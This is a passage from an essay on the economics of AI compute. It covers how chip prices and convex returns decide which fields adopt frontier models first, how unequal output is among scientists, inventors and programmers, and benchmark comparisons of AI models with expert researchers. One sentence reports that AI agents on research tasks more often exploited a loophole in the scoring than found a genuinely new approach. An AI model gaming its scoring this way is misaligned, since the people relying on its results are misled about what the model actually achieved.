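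A model's repeated attempts also tend to contain the same mistakes. In Iyengar's study of 128 mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved the average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96% of them at least once, but they solved only 61%, because the model almost never got 44 of the problems right. With many more tries, it got at least one right answer on 98% of the problems, but a majority vote picked the right answer only about 43% of the time. Using other AI models as judges has a similar weakness. On a related test, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

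More attempts can even make the result worse. Yano and colleagues study systems that score every answer and submit the one with the highest score. Suppose right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4. With a few attempts, right answers tend to score highest because their average is higher. With many attempts, the highest score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer, because wrong answers' scores vary more. Yano and colleagues' formula puts the crossover at roughly 23 attempts in this example.

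Making many attempts is therefore easiest to justify where checks are cheap and hard to cheat. Software can verify a formal proof, and anyone can time a program or see whether a cyberattack gets into a test system. Checking a research idea, however, may require an experiment that costs far more than the idea did.

Once a model is better than the best people, the next best option is usually another model, and the quality edge is the gap between the two. Convex returns then favour the leading model even if its lead is small. But a developer can sell the same model to everyone, which matters when rewards depend on being ahead of others. A trading firm gains much less from a better forecast if its rivals have the same one, whereas a drug that works helps patients however many laboratories used the same model. Checking the work also becomes harder because no expert can reliably judge it by reading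 it, so buyers have to rely on proofs, experiments and other tests that don't require a person who is better than the model.

### What a chip could earn

If a chip can run an AI that does a skilled person's job, the person's salary is a first guess at what the chip could earn. In his interview with Patel, Shulman considered a future version of Nvidia's H100 AI chip running an AI as good as a top engineer. The best software engineers earn millions of dollars a year, and an AI could work all 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person. Shulman concluded that such a chip could generate close to $10 million a year but would cost only tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000, it would earn back its price in just over a day. He argued that companies could then afford to pay ten times as much to have chip factories built faster.

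Patel made a more modest version of the argument in a 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He wrote that if an AI as good as an ordinary software engineer could run on the equivalent of one H100, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year at current salaries. That is 15 times the current spot price (the price for immediate rental) of about $1.90 an hour.

Patel doubts that supply will grow fast enough to prevent a large rise in price. The compute available to AI companies triples each year, and he breaks this down into three factors:

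- Better chip technology contributes a factor of 1.4.
- New factories contribute 1.2. A shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits will limit this factor until at least 2030.
- AI chips taking over factory capacity from other devices contributes 1.8. This will start to run out by the end of 2027, when AI will use 86% of the capacity for one leading type of chip.

One of his two conclusions about who would use the chips is that buyers would prefer the best models even more strongly than they do now. He bases this on the Alchian–Allen effect, which the economists Armen Alchian and William Allen described in 1964. Adding the same fixed cost to a good product and a mediocre one makes the good one relatively cheaper, so buyers shift towards it.

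Suppose two models each need one chip-hour for a job, and their developers charge $3 for the better model and $1 for the weaker one, on top of the cost of the chip. At $2 per chip-hour, the totals are $5 and $3, so the better model costs 67% more. At $20, the totals are $23 and $21, so it costs only about 10% more. This narrowing of the relative price gap is well established for ordinary goods. Hummels and Skiba (2002), in *Shipping the Good Apples Out?*, strongly confirmed it with detailed data on international trade and shipping costs.

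Patel also expects the best models to be more efficient, which would strengthen the effect. If the weaker model needs two chip-hours for the job, the job costs $41 in total at the higher price. The developer of the better model could then charge up to $21 instead of $3 without making the job more expensive than with the weaker model.

The effect reverses if the better model needs much more compute. If it takes ten chip-hours and the weaker model takes one, the better model costs about 8 times as much when chips are cheap ($23 against $3) and almost 10 times as much when they are expensive ($203 against $21). This is a serious limitation because many of the best results come from longer reasoning or many attempts. One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay suggested that ten copies of a cheaper model might be a better use of chips than one copy of GPT-6. Another replied that on many tasks 1,000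 runs of the cheaper model would find no solution, while ten runs of a frontier model would. Both could be right about different tasks.

Patel also concludes that high chip prices would drive out many popular uses of AI, such as making short videos for entertainment. Several readers objected that models are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls five- to tenfold a year, which would be 25- to 100-fold over two years. If chips became 15 times as expensive in that time, today's videos would still be cheaper to make than they are now. The estimate includes savings from better chips, which a shortage could wipe out, so the true margin is narrower. Even so, if chips became expensive, low-value uses would probably continue on cheaper models and get new capabilities later.

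### Value and price

Shulman and Patel both start from salaries that depend on engineers being scarce. Shulman's figure is 40 times as high as Patel's. A factor of four comes from the longer working week, and a factor of ten comes from using a star's pay instead of an ordinary engineer's. But star pay is a poor guide to the value of millions of copies. In Gabaix and Landier's model, the extra pay comes from differences in talent between managers, so it would disappear if every company could have the same manager.

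The chip analyst Dylan Patel made a similar point in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel* (2026), saying that a million new software engineers would lower the price of an engineer. Dwarkesh Patel had anticipated this objection. He compared AI workers to skilled immigrants, who according to most economists don't lower wages in the long run, because a larger workforce can specialise and innovate more. He conceded that AI labour might arrive too fast for the comparison to hold. One reader added that AI workers, unlike immigrants, don't buy things.

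In theory, the least valuable use that still gets chips sets the price of compute. If the best use of a chip is worth $10 million a year but the least valuable use still running is worth $20,000, every chip rents for about $20,000. Ide and Talamàs assume that compute is too scarce to do all the worthwhile work but plentiful enough that some AIs have to work without human help. A chip then rents for what an AI can produce alone, even though the same AI would produce more alongside an expert. Restrepo expects wages in the long run to depend on the cost of the compute needed to do the same work, so today's salaries can't keep the price of compute high permanently.

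*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) shows that the price of compute falls to zero if there are more chips than worthwhile problems to run on them. Creating a new problem costs money because somebody has to specify the job, supply the data, verify the result and make it safe to pay for. Garicano calls this the "packaging cost", which includes the checking cost. If an AI produces $80 of value on a task and the packaging costs $50, up to $30 is left to pay for compute. If the packaging costs $80 or more, nobody creates the task. Better checks would therefore increase demand for expensive AI.

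Competition determines who keeps the difference between value and price. A reader of Patel's essay argued that he had confused value with price. A chip might produce $250,000 of engineering work a year, but if many companies offer the same service, the chip's rent falls towards the cost of the next best alternative and the gains go to users. Dylan Patel believes that users already get most of the gains. SemiAnalysis, the research firm he founded, has spent on Claude at an annual rate as high as $10.95 million, and it reports that the value it gets from this lets it take market share from competitors.

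Recent prices give mixed support to the prediction of a large rise. SemiAnalysis reports that prices for one-year H100 rentals had risen 40% from their low in October 2025. Dylan Patel puts the usual cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. SpaceX could charge $25 million to $40 million because it had spare capacity available immediately. But Patel expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027, because builders usually need to sign up customers before they can borrow money for construction. That would be at most double the current price, far less than a 15-fold increase. Patel's firm sells analysis of this market, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

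An earlier compute shortage ended quickly. H100 rental prices dropped from $8 to $2 an hour as supply overtook demand, according to an analysis by Eugene Cheah, the founder of a company that hosts AI models (summarised in Willison, 2024). Dwarkesh Patel acknowledges that people have often been wrong about scarcity, but thinks compute is different because its supply responds more slowly than that of metals and other commodities.

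These objections are strong against a prediction that every chip will rent for $250,000 a year. They are weaker against the argument about first use, which requires only that some uses are worth much more per chip-hour than others. Whether a chip rents for $2 an hour or $20, buyers with the most valuable uses can outbid the rest. But because of diminishing returns, scarce compute should spread across several fields instead of all going to the most valuable one. After a company has given compute to its best research projects, the next one may be worth less than the best project in another field.

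### The predicted order

The table ranks seven fields by how soon their best projects should justify the most expensive AI. The ranking is a judgement based on the adoption rule, since nobody has measured all of the rule's terms for each field.

| Rank | Use | What one good result can affect | How buyers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI research | All of a company's later experiments and models | Experiments that use scarce compute |
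| 2 | Trading | All the money a firm can put into a strategy | Market results, which are fast but noisy |
| 3 | Chip design | Every chip made to that design | Simulation, then months of manufacturing |
| 4 | Security | Every computer running the flawed software | Trying the attack or the repair |
| 5 | Drug discovery | Every patient who could take the drug | Laboratory tests, then years of trials |
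| 6 | Mathematics | Usually a few specialists, sometimes a whole field | Proof-checking software |
| 7 | Everyday software | Usually one company's product | Tests and human review |

AI research comes first because its results apply widely and take effect quickly. Shulman pointed out that a better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards, while better AI software can run immediately on all the chips a company already owns. Dylan Patel believes the best AI is worth far more to the companies that build it than to outside customers, although how those companies divide their compute is a separate question.

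Trading is second because a tiny edge can apply to billions of dollars. That edge depends on rivals not having it, which would explain why a trading firm might want exclusive access to a model. Jane Street reportedly obtained exclusive access to a fast version of GPT-5.6.

The middle positions are less certain. Security could move above chip design, since its checks are cheaper and a defender may have only days before an attacker finds the same flaw. In drug discovery, if a drug would be worth $2 billion, raising its chance of success by one percentage point is worth $20 million. The company would have to run the trials anyway, so they add little to the cost of checking, but they delay the reward by years. A reader of Patel's essay argued that a smarter model helps less once progress depends on what happens in human bodies.

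A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, so a frontier model may succeed where a cheaper one produces nothing of value. Checking a proof also takes little effort if it is in a form that software can read. Mathematics ranks low only because few buyers would earn much from most proofs.

Everyday software ranks last, even though total spending on it may be very large, because code that works is often nearly as useful as the best possible code. Programs that run on millions of machines are an exception and could rank near the top.

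Restrepo's long-run theory partly supports this order. He separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. His examples include scientific progress and national security for the first, and customer support and design for the second. He calls these examples illustrative, and they concern an economy in which AI can already do everything.

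One way to test the ranking is to measure how often buyers in each field choose the strongest model, the longest reasoning or the fastest service when a cheaper option is available. If customer support teams chose these as readily as trading firms and chip designers, the rule would be wrong or some other factor would matter more. For example, rich companies might buy the best model for everything. Total spending would be a poor test, because a very common task can use a lot of compute even if each job uses only a little.

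The ranking would also fail if high-stakes buyers mostly relied on many attempts by cheap models, or if prices fell so quickly that everyone got each new capability within weeks. Early use by AI companies is weak evidence, because they have their models before anyone else and need to test them. Stronger evidence would be that they kept scarce chips for research when customers were offering to pay well for them. If they gave as much compute to their own routine office work as to choosing experiments, convex returns would explain little about who uses frontier AI first.

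## How unequal output is among scientists, inventors and programmers

Because pay is a poor guide to ability, researchers have also counted what people produce. Papers, patents and working programs are easy to count, and a small minority produces a large share of them. But a scientist's paper count depends on laboratory, co-authors and luck as well as ability, and a citation count also depends on how well known the scientist already is.

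### Papers per scientist

*The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), by the statistician Alfred Lotka, counted the papers of physicists and chemists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*^*a*, where *a* was 2.02 for the physicists and 1.89 for the chemists. This became known as Lotka's law, and *a* is usually rounded to 2.

For every 10,000 authors with one paper, the rounded law predicts 2,500 with two, 100 with ten and one with a hundred. If nobody writes more than 100 papers and each paper has a single author, the roughly 6% of authors with ten or more papers write 45% of the total.

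Lotka's law is least certain for the most productive authors. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017) found that Lotka left them out of his calculation and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of his counts, a method statisticians now consider unreliable. The omission matters because these authors strongly affect the average. If the most productive author has 1,000 papers instead of 100, the law's average rises from 3.2 papers per author to 4.6.

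The physicist William Shockley collected publication records from large laboratories and proposed an explanation in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical case, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote much of the total.

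Shockley argued that a scientist needs several abilities to publish a paper, and that weakness in any of them reduces the benefit of the others. He listed eight: finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, submitting the paper and persisting with revisions. If output is proportional to the product of all eight, someone who is 50% better at each will publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

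Suppose each ability is equally likely to be ordinary (1) or strong (1.5), independently of the others. The table compares people with different numbers of strong abilities.

| Strong abilities | Share of people | Output if abilities multiply | Output if abilities add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11% | 2.3 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 27% | 5.1 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 11% | 11.4 | 1.38 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 25.6 | 1.5 |

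The number of strong abilities per person is spread symmetrically around four, but output is skewed. People with six or more are 14% of the population and produce 32% of the output. With many such factors, output approaches a lognormal distribution, which means its logarithm follows a bell curve. This happens because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Kremer's O-ring model uses the same arithmetic, but it multiplies the skills of different workers on a team.

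Shockley's factors could be circumstances as well as abilities. A good supervisor, a skilled technician or a light teaching load could each raise output by some percentage, and these advantages would multiply in the same way. An ecology blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, finds roots of Shockley's later eugenics in this paper. That is one reason to be wary of explaining the whole spread by personal traits, and his data can't separate those traits from circumstances.

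### How heavy is the tail?

Psychologists long assumed that job performance follows a normal distribution, as height does. Some designed rating systems that forced supervisors' scores into that shape. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) tested the assumption on 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In 186 of the samples, a Pareto distribution fitted better than a normal one. A Pareto distribution is a power law, like Lotka's, and has a much heavier tail than a normal distribution.

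Their largest study covered 490,185 researchers in 54 fields and counted each person's articles in the field's top five journals over nine and a half years. The top 1% produced 10% of the output and the top 5% produced 26%. In agriculture, 460 authors had ten or more articles, compared with about 35 expected under a normal distribution. Across all fields, a researcher at about the 99.9th percentile had 25 more articles than the median researcher, compared with six more expected under a normal distribution.

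The study included only people with at least one article in a top journal, so it leaves out the many researchers who had none. This kind of selection can make a normal distribution look like a power law. Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* describes this as the key demonstration in a 2014 critique by Beck, Beatty and Sackett. Suppose ability is normally distributed and a journal accepts only people more than two standard deviations above average. About 73% of them will be within half a standard deviation of the threshold, 21% within the next half and 6% beyond that. A chart of this group falls steeply, with a few people far to the right, much like a power law.

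In *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, the same critics set out seven conditions that a measure must meet before it can show how job performance is distributed. For example, it must reflect people's behaviour and combine many behaviours. Emmy nominations and election victories, which O'Boyle and Aguinis also used, depend heavily on other people's decisions.

Another weakness was that O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only two distributions. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven across 229 samples, which included bank tellers and call centre staff as well as stars. In 75% of the samples, the best fit was a distribution with an exponential tail, which falls away faster than a power law.

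In a simple exponential distribution, the top 10% of people produce about a third of the output, while in one power law that Joo and colleagues use as an illustration, they produce 99.5%. Most human output seems to be closer to the exponential distribution.

Joo and colleagues also connect each shape with a cause. They associate power laws with rare, unpredictable jumps in output, and lognormal distributions with feedback, in which past success makes later gains larger. Exponential tails suggest that some people add to their output at a faster steady rate, which favours lasting differences between people or their jobs over luck that compounds. But the evidence is indirect, because different processes can produce similar curves, and a faster rate could come from better equipment instead of greater ability.

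### Inventors

Patents are spread about as unequally among inventors as papers are among scientists. *Inventive Productivity* (Francis Narin and Anthony Breitzman, 1995) found a pattern like Lotka's among semiconductor inventors. The value of inventions is even more unequal. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff, 2000) examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations, and found that the top 10% in each earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns.

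An inventor may have one extremely valuable patent and several worthless ones, and may not have known beforehand which would be valuable. So the best 10% of inventors could not necessarily have earned most of the money again.

Upbringing also affects who invents. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell and colleagues linked patent records to US tax data for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Differences in early test scores explained less than a third of the gap. So some people who could have been among the best inventors probably never tried, which fits Autor's point that talent is costly to discover.

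In *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified about 2,000 of the most influential academic AI scientists and followed 22,000 of their former students and postdoctoral researchers who took jobs in the United States. Companies that hired these former students and researchers became 8% to 13% more productive, after allowing for labour and capital. They also tended to obtain more AI patents.

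The data are preliminary, and ambitious companies may have hired elite graduates while making other improvements. The study also compares companies with and without such graduates, so it can't show how much better an elite graduate is than a very good one from elsewhere.

### The programmer who was 28 times as fast

Many people in the software industry believe that the best programmers are ten or more times as productive as the rest. This belief comes largely from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), in which Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant tested whether programmers worked faster at an interactive terminal than by submitting jobs and waiting for the results. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote one program to solve algebra problems and another to find a way through a maze.

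The differences between programmers were much larger than those between the two ways of working. One programmer spent 170 hours debugging the algebra program and another spent six, a ratio of 28 to 1.

Lutz Prechelt explained what was wrong with this figure in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading* (1999). It mixed people who had used the terminal with people who hadn't. A few had also written in assembly language, which is much slower to work in than the language most of the others used. Prechelt also objected to comparing the slowest person with the fastest, because one very slow person can determine the ratio.

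Across many later experiments, a typical person in the slowest quarter usually took 2 to 3 times as long as a typical person in the fastest quarter, and rarely more than 4 times as long.

Prechelt's figures are compatible with much larger gaps between individuals. If working times are lognormal and his ratio is 4, the slowest of 12 programmers will typically take about 7 times as long as the fastest, and the slowest of 1,000 about 49 times as long. A company may be right that its best programmer is 50 times as fast as its worst, but that figure depends mostly on how many programmers it has.

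These experiments come closer to measuring ability than the publication data do, because everyone had the same task and nobody's reputation affected the result. But they measured speed on small, well-defined jobs. If one programmer finishes in a quarter of the time, a company can often get the same amount of work from four slower ones. Rosen's conditions for a superstar effect don't hold when quantity can replace quality in this way. Four slower programmers can't replace one who finds a design they would never think of, but the timings don't measure that ability.

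### When a star dies or has to leave

Besides writing their own papers, star scientists may affect the output of colleagues, who may learn from them or compete with them. This effect is hard to measure by comparing scientists who work with stars to those who don't, because stars choose good collaborators. To avoid this problem, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. It compared their surviving co-authors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had lived.

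The co-authors' output, with papers in widely cited journals counted more heavily, fell by 5% to 8% and never recovered. The drop took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because the star's last ideas and grants kept projects going. Co-authors who worked on topics most similar to the star's lost about 12%. Those who had worked at the star's institution lost no more than those elsewhere.

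Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the stars' co-authors had lost a source of ideas, though they couldn't rule out that the stars had also helped with journal editors. To test whether stars had mattered mainly for money and contacts, they checked whether losses were larger among co-authors of stars who had recently helped decide which projects received government grants, or who were especially central in the network of elite scientists. They found no clear sign of this in either group. Losing a highly cited star did more damage, but losing an especially well-funded one did not.

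A similar study of inventors raises doubts about how much of this effect is special to stars. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell followed the collaborators of US inventors who died young. Most of the inventors who died weren't stars. Eight years later, their collaborators' patents, weighted by citations, were down 15% and their earnings were down 4%. The two studies measure different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly. But losing a close collaborator can evidently reduce an inventor's patents and earnings, even when many people are as able as the one who died.

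The effect on scientists who did not collaborate with the star is different. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the research areas of 452 star life scientists who died while still active, this time including deaths after a long illness. Compared with similar areas whose stars survived, papers by the star's collaborators fell by 21% and papers by everyone else rose by 9%. Within five years, the increase had offset the decline.

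The additional papers came mostly from newcomers to the area rather than the star's established competitors. The newcomers worked on the area's central questions but drew on more recent research and rarely cited the star. The increase was largest among the most highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that living stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep newcomers out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star on the star's own subject.

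A star can be very valuable to collaborators and still add little to a field's total output, because some of the star's work replaces work that others would have done.

University departments that lost star scientists in Nazi Germany struggled to recover. The government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933, and Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these events to compare the effects of losing people and losing facilities. When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by a quarter as much, and only temporarily.

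Dismissing a star did far more damage because stars attracted other successful scientists, as Kremer's model predicts. A department's losses therefore overstate the star's own ability, since they include the work of people who would have followed the star there.

Waldinger cautioned in an LSE article that modern science relies much more on expensive equipment, so the lesson for today is unclear. Research from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2021) supports that caution. Scientists who lost specialised equipment or materials in laboratory fires, floods and explosions produced much less for a long time, while those who lost only general equipment recovered quickly.

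### Luck and circumstance

Success can also lead to more success without any difference in ability. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price called this cumulative advantage. His paper *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* showed that it could produce both Lotka's law and the very unequal distribution of citations.

Suppose two equally good papers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them at random, with a probability proportional to the citations it already has. After many citations, there is an even chance that one paper will have at least three times as many as the other. Adler's account of how equally talented singers end up with very different audiences is similar. Citations are therefore better evidence of recognition than of ability, especially when the gap between papers grew slowly from a small early lead.

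Luck also affects when scientists do their best work. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, found that the paper with the most citations after ten years was equally likely to be a scientist's first, last or any in between. Scientists tend to have their greatest success fairly early because they publish more papers then, not because each paper is better.

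Sinatra and colleagues also found stable differences between scientists, although this result is sometimes taken to mean that scientific success is mostly luck. In their model, a paper's citations equal *Q* × *p*, where *Q* differs between scientists but stays the same throughout a career, and *p* is drawn at random for each paper from a distribution that everyone shares. A high *Q* might reflect ability, but it could also come from a prestigious university or a fashionable subject.

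Luck can hide large differences in *Q* when comparing only a few papers. Suppose one scientist's *Q* is twice another's, and the logarithm of *p* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A random paper by the better scientist will beat a random paper by the other only about 69% of the time. Scientists who publish more also get more chances at a large *p*, just as a cheap AI model can sometimes match a better one by making many attempts.

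Performance also depends on the employer. The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* describes research by Boris Groysberg of Harvard Business School and two colleagues on leading investment analysts. Stars who changed firms did worse afterwards than colleagues who stayed, even though analysts who move often cover the same companies for the same clients. Stars who brought their teams with them were not greatly affected.

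Part of the decline could arise because analysts chose to move, since someone who expects a bad year may be keener to leave. Groysberg's work on American football gives the teamwork explanation more support. Wide receivers, who coordinate closely with teammates, did worse after changing teams, while punters, who mostly just kick the ball, did not.

Hiring a star can also hurt the people already there. At British law firms, practice areas that hired a star did worse over the next year than those that didn't, according to The Economist. Another study found that the arrival of a star analyst made existing colleagues perform worse, especially the lower-ranked ones. But collaborative stars at American biotech companies made their colleagues more productive.

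### Predicting who will be best

A buyer has to choose a worker or an AI model before seeing the results. *How Much Does Performance Differ Between People?* (2021), a review of the evidence by Benjamin Todd and Max Daniel, separates the spread of actual results from the spread that somebody could have predicted. The spread of actual results can be enormous. Among start-ups funded by the investment firm Y Combinator, the top 0.5% accounted for more than two thirds of their total market value. The predictable spread is smaller, because nobody can predict all the luck and circumstances that affect results, and Todd and Daniel found much less evidence about its size.

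O'Boyle and Aguinis note that after a century of research, models of job performance rarely explain more than half of the variation. Explaining half corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between predicted and actual performance. The table shows what an employer should expect from a candidate whose predicted performance is at the 99th percentile, assuming output is lognormal and the person at the 99th percentile produces about 16 times as much as the median.

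| Correlation between prediction and output | Typical output, relative to the median person |
|---|---|
| 1 (perfect prediction) | 16 times |
| 0.7 | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |

A candidate who will typically produce four times as much can still be worth a lot of money. But an employer who expects 16 times as much, because that was the gap in last year's results, will pay far too much. People with the best past results were partly lucky, and that luck usually won't be repeated.

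How much of the spread is predictable depends on the measure. Times on identical programming tasks mostly reflect ability. Citations, awards and analysts' rankings measure recognition, which is only loosely related to ability. Paper and patent counts fall between the two, and the studies of deaths and dismissals measure what people add to the work of others. Together, these measures make a severalfold gap between good and excellent researchers plausible, but they give little support for hundredfold gaps in ability, even where the gap in citations or pay is that large.

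None of these studies measured AI, and there are reasons to expect different results for it. A company can test a model on thousands of identical problems before buying it, but can't test a job applicant that way. It can also run many copies of the model with the same instructions and background documents, so the losses that analysts suffer when they leave their teams may matter less. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, while the scientists in a department have different ideas. This variety seems valuable, since after star scientists died, some of the most highly cited work in their fields came from people who had stayed out while the star was alive.

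## Controlled tests of AI against expert researchers

A direct way to test whether AI already supplies the scarce skill in AI research is to give models and experts the same problem, chips and amount of time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for two parts of research taste, designing experiments and interpreting their results, but not for choosing problems.

TasteVal has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn wrote and keep secret so that developers can't train models on them. The tasks include selecting training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. In an example that they published but didn't use in the test, participants start with about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and choose 500 million to train a small model. The score depends on how well that model predicts good text in each language.

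Participants describe an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. Participants don't write code, because a good judge of experiments may be a slow programmer. Other AI systems check that the agent gives no research advice. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours of clock time, whichever comes first.

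Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best of these attempts was the baseline. Each model made six attempts per task.

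### Ahead of the best expert

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest compute multiplier, 2.3, meaning the best expert on each task typically needed 2.3 times as much chip time to reach the same score. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, about 32 times as much.

The table shows some of the results. A final score of 0 matches a deliberately weak solution, and 1 matches the best expert's result.

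| | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31 to 1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

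The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks. Of these models, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. The order of the top four could easily change with a different set of tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident about the trend. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since (95% interval: 1.7 to 5 months). Final scores doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear sign of acceleration.

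Both trends can be true because progress on a task slows as easy improvements run out. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 0.12 to the score. A model that finishes 0.14 ahead of the expert is slightly more than one doubling ahead, so it would have reached the expert's final score with less than half the compute. A 14% better result and a 2.3-fold multiplier can describe the same performance. A company that is short of chips will care more about the multiplier, while one that needs a better result than anyone has had before will care more about the final score.

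The multiplier saves little money on tasks this small. Forty hours on an H100 cost $100 at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn use, so a 2.3-fold multiplier saves about $57. It would save about $57 million on a $100 million budget, but nobody has shown that it holds for experiments on that scale. Real AI development also runs many experiments in parallel, while TasteVal allows only one at a time.

Paying for more reasoning seemed to help. Claude Opus 5's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then tried a version that had to keep working until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This version was a further 38% more efficient and cost 53% more, although the interval included no improvement. That would be poor value on a task with $100 of chip time, but it could be a bargain for a company whose experiments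 cost far more than the model's reasoning.

### How good was the best expert?

With 24 experts and eight tasks, the baseline for each task was the best of about three people. If the experts were a random sample of their profession, the best of three would typically be at about the 75th percentile, and a group of three would have a 3% chance of including anyone from the top 1%.

The difference could matter if research taste is as unequal as scientific output. Suppose experts' efficiency is lognormal, and an expert one standard deviation above the median is 1.65 times as efficient as the median expert. A one-in-a-hundred expert would then be about 2.1 times as efficient as a typical best of three experts, and a one-in-a-thousand expert about 3.1 times. Opus 5.5, at 2.3 times, would fall between them.

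The experts' pay also suggests that they weren't superstars. Jaffe and Sherburn valued the experts' time at $119 an hour, or roughly $240,000 a year for full-time work, a tiny fraction of what star researchers earn. TasteVal therefore can't show that AI matches star researchers.

In other ways, the comparison put the models at a disadvantage. The baseline was the best human attempt, which probably included some luck, while a model's multiplier was an average over all its attempts. For the price of one expert, a company could run 32 attempts by Opus 5.5 and keep the best.

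If the trend continues, even a star researcher who is ten times as efficient as the baseline would be only about six months ahead of the best model on tasks like these.

### Optimisation or taste?

An obvious objection to TasteVal is that it measures how well models optimise a score, and that good taste includes having new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn raise this objection themselves. They used Claude Fable 5 to sort 540 of the models' final solutions into four groups:

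- **Tuned** solutions follow an existing recipe and adjust its settings.
- **Composed** solutions combine published methods in a way that nobody had published.
- **Modified** solutions change the structure of at least one published method.
- **Invented** solutions contain a structural part that is new to the literature.

None of the 540 experiments was classed as Invented, nor were any of about 1,600 others from the most successful attempts. Better results mostly came from combining known methods rather than just adjusting settings. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a similar result from other AI research tasks, where only three of 252 solutions (1.2%) were novel. When agents departed from standard methods, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a new approach that worked.

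But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their final solutions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. Combining known methods seems to be the best way to do well on a roughly week-long task with a clear score. TasteVal can't show whether experts are better than AI at having new ideas, because it gave neither much reason to try.

The experts were better at judging whether a result was more than random variation. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

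Models are also improving only slowly at predicting how experiments will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models' predictions with the guess that the next score will equal the last one. Models have closed about half the gap between the error of that guess and the smallest error that random variation allows. At the current rate, they would close 90% of it in 2030.

### When people become better value

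A model can beat an expert over one week and still fall behind on a longer project. Tom Cunningham and colleagues (METR, 2026) ran a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They found that the "expenditure horizon", the spending level at which people become better value than AI, was at most about $3,000.

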